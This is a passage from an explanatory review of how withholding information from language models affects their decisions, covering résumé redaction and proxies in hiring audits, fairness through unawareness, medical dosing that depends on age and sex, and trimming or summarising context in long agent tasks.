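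Leaving a fact out of a reply is probably easier than keeping it from changing the odds of a "yes". GPT-6 Sol's result therefore doesn't show that the model, when told to ignore a fact, would make the same loan decision as it would if it had never seen that fact. Running the comparison with redacted cases on GPT-6 Sol would test this directly.

### Gathering facts in one context and deciding in another

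Redaction is simple when the unwanted detail is in a known place, such as the name at the top of a résumé. An assistant that searches the web has a harder problem, because it has to read a page to find out whether anything on it is relevant. Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting the prompt down to the core facts of the case. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose making the final decision in a fresh context, which would also include the source of each fact.

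For the hotel booking, one model instance would read the search results and record each hotel's price, cancellation policy and walking time to the station, with the source of each fact. A second instance would receive that list and the traveller's rule, but not the review of Hotel B's lobby.

The review could then affect the choice only by changing the list. If the list is the same with and without the review, the choice is the same too, apart from ordinary randomness. The system is also easier to check, because a person can compare a recorded price with its source.

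The instance that compiles the list is the weak point because it does read the review. After reading praise for Hotel B, it might overlook the cancellation policy or stop searching too soon. Zheng and colleagues warn that this step could omit or distort relevant facts. They recommend testing whether the design reduces the influence of irrelevant content while still letting new, relevant evidence change the decision, but they haven't run that test.

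*From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this question in web research. It gave models search results that were clearly useless, so the right next step was to search again. Nearly all the models did about 15 to 30% better when the results appeared as outside information than when the context showed the model had run the search itself.

The researchers then built a research agent with two steps that don't receive its full history. The first chooses which pages to open, and the second checks the reasoning behind the final answer. With GPT-4o, the agent correctly answered 61.8% of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants. It scored 59.4% without the first step and 57.0% without the second.

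Those drops amount to four and eight questions, so chance could explain them. Removing the final check also left the agent with no check at all, so the comparison can't show that isolation helped, rather than checking itself. The researchers did compare their check with an ordinary one on competition mathematics, and GPT-4.1's score on the 2024 problems rose from 49.3% to 74.7%. But their check also examined each step of the reasoning separately, which may account for much of the gain. They acknowledge that the page filter can discard a relevant page, after which the agent may still give a confident answer.

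## What does withholding information cost, and when does it fail?

Removing names from a model's input prevents them from influencing its decision, but can leave the difference in outcomes between groups about as large as before. Removing a patient's sex can make a diagnosis wrong. Agents on long tasks often do better with less context, provided that the filter doesn't remove information the task requires.

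### Real job applications without names

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire") based on the résumé and interview transcript.

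The researchers then calculated the adverse impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for another. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators treat a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign.

Which groups did better depended on the cut-off rating for selection. When only a 5 counted, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and men and women did almost equally well. When a 3 was enough, the groups differed little. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise.

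Next, the researchers removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious signs of race and gender, such as mentions of a husband or wife. Some of GPT-3.5's ratings changed, but the adverse impact ratios changed relatively little.

The ratio compares different people, so it can differ from 1 simply because one group has more teaching experience. It therefore doesn't prove that the model was guessing applicants' race and gender from the redacted files. There was also little name bias to remove, since hiring rates differed by a few percentage points when the researchers changed only the names and similar details.

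To find out what the redacted files still revealed, the researchers converted each file into a list of numbers representing its content. They trained a simple statistical classifier on half the files to predict race and gender, then tested it on the rest. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%. It still predicted both traits quite accurately after redaction, though generally less well than before. In the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the journal version of the study, redaction made little difference to the predictions. The researchers had switched to a larger model for converting the text, which may have captured subtler clues.

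Dialect and jobs held mostly by one sex may be clues to an applicant's race or sex. A classifier trained to detect race can show that the information is present, but not that the hiring model uses it.

### A college as a proxy

A proxy is a detail that remains after redaction and still reveals the trait. Suppose 20% of applicants in group A and 1% in group B list a certain college, and a model raises its interview rate by 10 percentage points for anyone who does. The groups are otherwise identical. With all the names removed, the college still adds this much to each group's interview rate:

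Group A: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 points

Group B: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points

The remaining gap is 1.9 points, or 19 extra interviews for group A if each group has 1,000 applicants. An audit that swapped only the names would show no effect, because the names have none.

If the groups are equally large, about 95% of the applicants who list the college belong to group A. But 80% of group A don't list it and get no benefit. A proxy can therefore reveal some people's group almost perfectly and still produce a small average gap between the groups.

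Deleting the college would close the gap. This would remove a bias if the model is responding to race, as Karvonen and Marks suspected when models favoured alumni of historically Black colleges, but it would discard evidence of merit if the college teaches a skill the job requires.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested other proxies on 18 models. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real jobs in Singapore, excluding jobs that required a particular language. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. Models identified the candidate's ethnicity and gender from these details with F1 scores above 0.9, and tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men. Asking models for a short explanation before the verdict didn't reliably reduce these differences and sometimes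 made them larger.

The experiment shows that proxies can change decisions, but it probably exaggerates how easy they are to spot. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as volunteering at a mosque for Malay candidates and baking for women, and put several on the same résumé, while many real applicants list none.

Some apparent failures of redaction may also result from how the test is designed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found, in 41,717 comparisons of résumé pairs, that when a model was forced to pick a winner, format and position effects alone could produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing ties, showing each pair in both orders, and also having the models score each résumé separately.

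### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers were arguing about redaction long before companies used language models to screen résumés. They call the idea fairness through unawareness. If x is the rest of a person's file and the trait is either 0 or 1, a decision rule c satisfies it when

c(x, 0) = c(x, 1)

for every x. The usual objection is that x contains proxies. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list education, occupation, income and working hours as possible proxies for gender. An employer can't remove all of these from a résumé and still have much to judge.

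Leaving out the trait can also reduce accuracy without reducing discrimination. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this on prediction models in four policy settings:

| Setting | Effect of removing the trait |
|---|---|
| School crowdfunding | Somewhat fairer, but disparities remained |
| Student outcomes | Somewhat fairer, but disparities remained and precision fell |
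| Housing safety | No change in fairness or accuracy |
| Mental health of inmates | Somewhat less fair on average |

Those models were trained on data that lacked the trait, so they could learn to rely on its proxies. A language model that receives a redacted résumé isn't retrained, so the effects may not be the same size. But it already has associations between hobbies, jobs and groups of people from its original training.

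A trait can also change what other facts mean. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that blinding a lender can leave the bank and both groups of borrowers worse off. Suppose two groups are equally large and half of each own their homes. In group A, 90% of owners and 30% of renters would repay a loan, while in group B the figures are reversed. A bank that needs a 65% repayment rate to break even would lend to owners in A and renters in B. If it doesn't know who belongs to which group, it expects 60% of both owners and renters to repay, so it lends to nobody. Real groups rarely differ this neatly, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever a fact means different things for different people.

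Without a record of the trait, it is also impossible to check whether outcomes are unequal. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported race or gender for their applicants, so they coded both by watching the interview videos. In a sample of 50 applicants, a second coder agreed with the first on gender 98% of the time and on race 90% of the time. An employer can avoid this problem by keeping the traits in a separate record that auditors can read but the model can't.

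A defender of blinding can reply that it is meant to guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes, so two applicants whose redacted files are identical have the same chance of an interview. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains that people often defend unawareness as a way to avoid disparate treatment, the American legal term for decisions based explicitly on a protected trait.

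The reply is convincing for names, which an employer doesn't need to judge an application. Deleting a name guarantees that it can't affect the judgment, and anti-bias instructions often failed to ensure even that. But the guarantee covers only the name, so the employer still has to check the outcomes.

### When the answer depends on sex or age

In medicine, removing a trait such as age or sex from a patient's file may leave too little information for a correct answer. Doctors measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys filter. Under the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a standard formula, a result of 1.2 mg/dL means a filtration rate of about 83 for a 30-year-old man and about 46 for an 80-year-old woman, which is low enough that a doctor might reduce her dose of some drugs. With only the blood result, a model would have to give both patients the same advice,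 and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

The bank in the example above had the same problem, because it couldn't interpret home ownership without knowing the group, but here withholding the information results in an unsafe dose.

Some traits can still be left out. The 2021 equation uses age and sex but drops the race adjustment that its 2009 predecessor included. A hospital could similarly decide trait by trait, keeping age and sex for a dosing question while removing the patient's name and income.

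The model may misuse a trait that stays in its context. The hospital could run the same case with and without the patient's sex and have a clinician review the cases where the advice differs. That would take an extra run per case and some of the clinician's time, but nobody would have to decide in advance that sex never matters.

### Shopping requests with less to read

Withholding information can also make a model more reliable when fairness isn't at stake. In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave web agents 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay. Each request mixed useful information with personal details. For example, a user looking for affordable glucose test strips might mention having type 2 diabetes, being divorced and living on $1,000 a month.

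The researchers had labelled each detail as relevant or irrelevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed the irrelevant ones, and the researchers checked its work by hand. They tested two software frameworks for running agents, Browser-Use and AutoGen, on requests written in three styles. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after the removal:

| Site and style of request | Browser-Use, before | Browser-Use, after | AutoGen, before | AutoGen, after |
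|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, chat | 82.1 | 100.0 | 85.2 | 92.6 |
| Amazon, email | 92.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Amazon, direct request | 89.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| eBay, chat | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| eBay, email | 93.3 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| eBay, direct request | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 96.7 |

The largest gain, 17.9 points, probably amounts to five tasks out of 28. The average gain was 7.6 points for Browser-Use and 1.4 for AutoGen, which had little room to improve. The paper also reports Browser-Use's overall success rising from 73.4% to 99.4%, but the table implies the rate started at about 92%.

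Another weakness of the Browser-Use results is that the model running the agent also judged whether the task had succeeded. A shorter request may have made the model more confident of success without making it shop any better.

Telling the agent not to use irrelevant information seems to have made it disclose more. In a small test with 13 invented users, its disclosures of irrelevant details rose from 59 to 86 per 100 actions. Removing the details prevents such disclosures but doesn't always improve performance. AgentDAM's filter, for example, lowered task completion. However, that filter relied on GPT-4o to work out what the agent needed, whereas people had already labelled every detail in the shopping requests.

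### Trimming and summarising long tasks

An agent that works for hours accumulates search results, error messages and old plans. Developers can delete the older material, replace it with a summary, or hand parts of the task to other agents that report only their conclusions.

Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, found large gains on a routine office task. GPT-5 had to split 50 hotel bills into separate expenses in Microsoft's accounting software, until exactly $0.00 remained. These are averages over five runs:

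| What the agent kept | Bills completed | Tokens (millions) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 1.48 | 14.6 |
| Last five tool calls and results | 79.0% | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| Last five, plus a summary of earlier ones | 91.6% | 0.55 | 5.8 |

This task suits trimming because each tool result shows the current state of the form, so earlier results are out of date. But adding the summary helped more than the trimming had, so some of the deleted history was useful. The Microsoft researchers present the result as strong evidence for this type of workflow, not for agents in general.

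Searching the web is less predictable, since an early result may turn out to matter much later. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, compared seven methods on three sets of difficult questions. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the full history and five of the methods:

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
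| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summarise when the context gets long | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Delete all tool results except the last | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep only the latest tool results | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Keep the latest and summarise when long | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Delegate to sub-agents that return summaries | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Delegation was the best of the seven methods for Qwen and the worst for GLM, so a developer can't rely on another model's results to choose a method.

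With the full history, the models often gave up or submitted a doubtful answer long before the context window was full, and did so more often as failed searches piled up. Telling them to continue barely helped, but removing old material made them search for longer. On the hardest questions, delegation raised Qwen's accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0%, but also raised its tool calls from about 22 to 57 per question. With delegation, Qwen reached a limit before answering 30.4% of the questions, compared with none without it.

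Some of the gain therefore comes from extra searching rather than a cleaner context. Xia and colleagues also ran the ordinary agent several times and discarded the runs that ended in doubt. With the same number of tool calls, this matched or beat the best trimming method on one of the three question sets, but trimming did better on the other two.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found instead that their agent did worse with a compressed history than with the full one, even though it could look up anything it had forgotten. The agent ran on MiniMax-M3 and operated simulated apps. Summaries were no better than deleting the oldest material, except under the tightest limit, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. The number of tasks that the agent completed in one run but not in another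 also rose under stronger compression.

To isolate the cause, the researchers restarted the agent from the same point with and without the latest compression. With the compression, the agent's next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and the agent then repeated more of its earlier work. A summary can preserve the facts but fail to make clear what the agent has already done.

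The damage can be worse if the summary itself fails. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use the command line, describes a run in which a configuration error caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30.

### Who decides what to withhold?

A filter has to read the material before removing anything, and it can make mistakes. Even people's labels can be doubtful. In the shopping example, Roh and colleagues classed the user's income of $1,000 a month as irrelevant, although the user had asked for affordable test strips.

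A filter can be fairly accurate and still do more harm than good. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from the unfiltered material and would answer 90% correctly if only the irrelevant parts were gone. The filter removes all of those, but it also removes each necessary fact 5% of the time, and the model fails whenever a fact is missing:

| Facts needed | Chance that all survive | Accuracy with the filter |
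|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 54% |

The filter helps on questions that need one fact but hurts on those that need three, so a developer who tested it only on one-fact questions would overestimate its value.

Irrelevant material can also mislead the model that is supposed to filter it out. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 80% to 40% when the filtering model could see the assistant's mistaken replies. Telling it to rely only on what the user had asked for did not bring accuracy back to 80%. Similarly, if one model summarises job applications for another and leaves out the names, it could still describe two identical careers differently because it has read the names itself.

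A faithful summary preserves mistakes along with everything else, so it doesn't solve the problem. On 107 database questions from the same paper, accuracy was 56.1% with the full conversation, 53.3% with faithful summaries, and 75.7% when the second model rebuilt the request from the user's messages. Rebuilding the request discarded nearly everything the assistant had written, including the passages that had helped, instead of picking out the bad ones. The method works only if the user's messages contain everything the task requires, and omitting past replies failed badly when they held the results of tool calls.

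*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes checking each entry in a summary against the tool results or earlier notes it came from, and deleting any entry without support. This should catch invented facts, but it can't catch important facts the summary left out. Finding those requires comparing the summary with the original material.

Another option is to let the user decide what stays in the conversation history. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes a chatbot whose users can ask for changes to that history, such as removing a digression. The 17 people who tried it found it clearer and easier to correct than an ordinary chat, though 15 of them worked in technology and the study didn't measure whether the answers improved. The user knows what is out of date, but a model still rewrites the history and can introduce errors. The method also depends on the user noticing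 the problem, and the person being judged may not be the user. A job applicant, for example, has no access to the employer's conversation with the model.

### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on whether the irrelevant information is in a known place, is mixed with facts the model needs, or might turn out to be relevant.

| Irrelevant information | Remedy | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A name or pronoun on a job application | Redact it | Outcomes by group, using a record the model never receives |
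| Reviews, old replies or stored notes mixed with needed facts | Use a fresh context | Whether every needed fact is included |
| The order of the options | Average over orders | How often the verdict reverses |
| A patient's sex, a college or another detail that may matter | Keep it and test | Paired cases in which it should make no difference |
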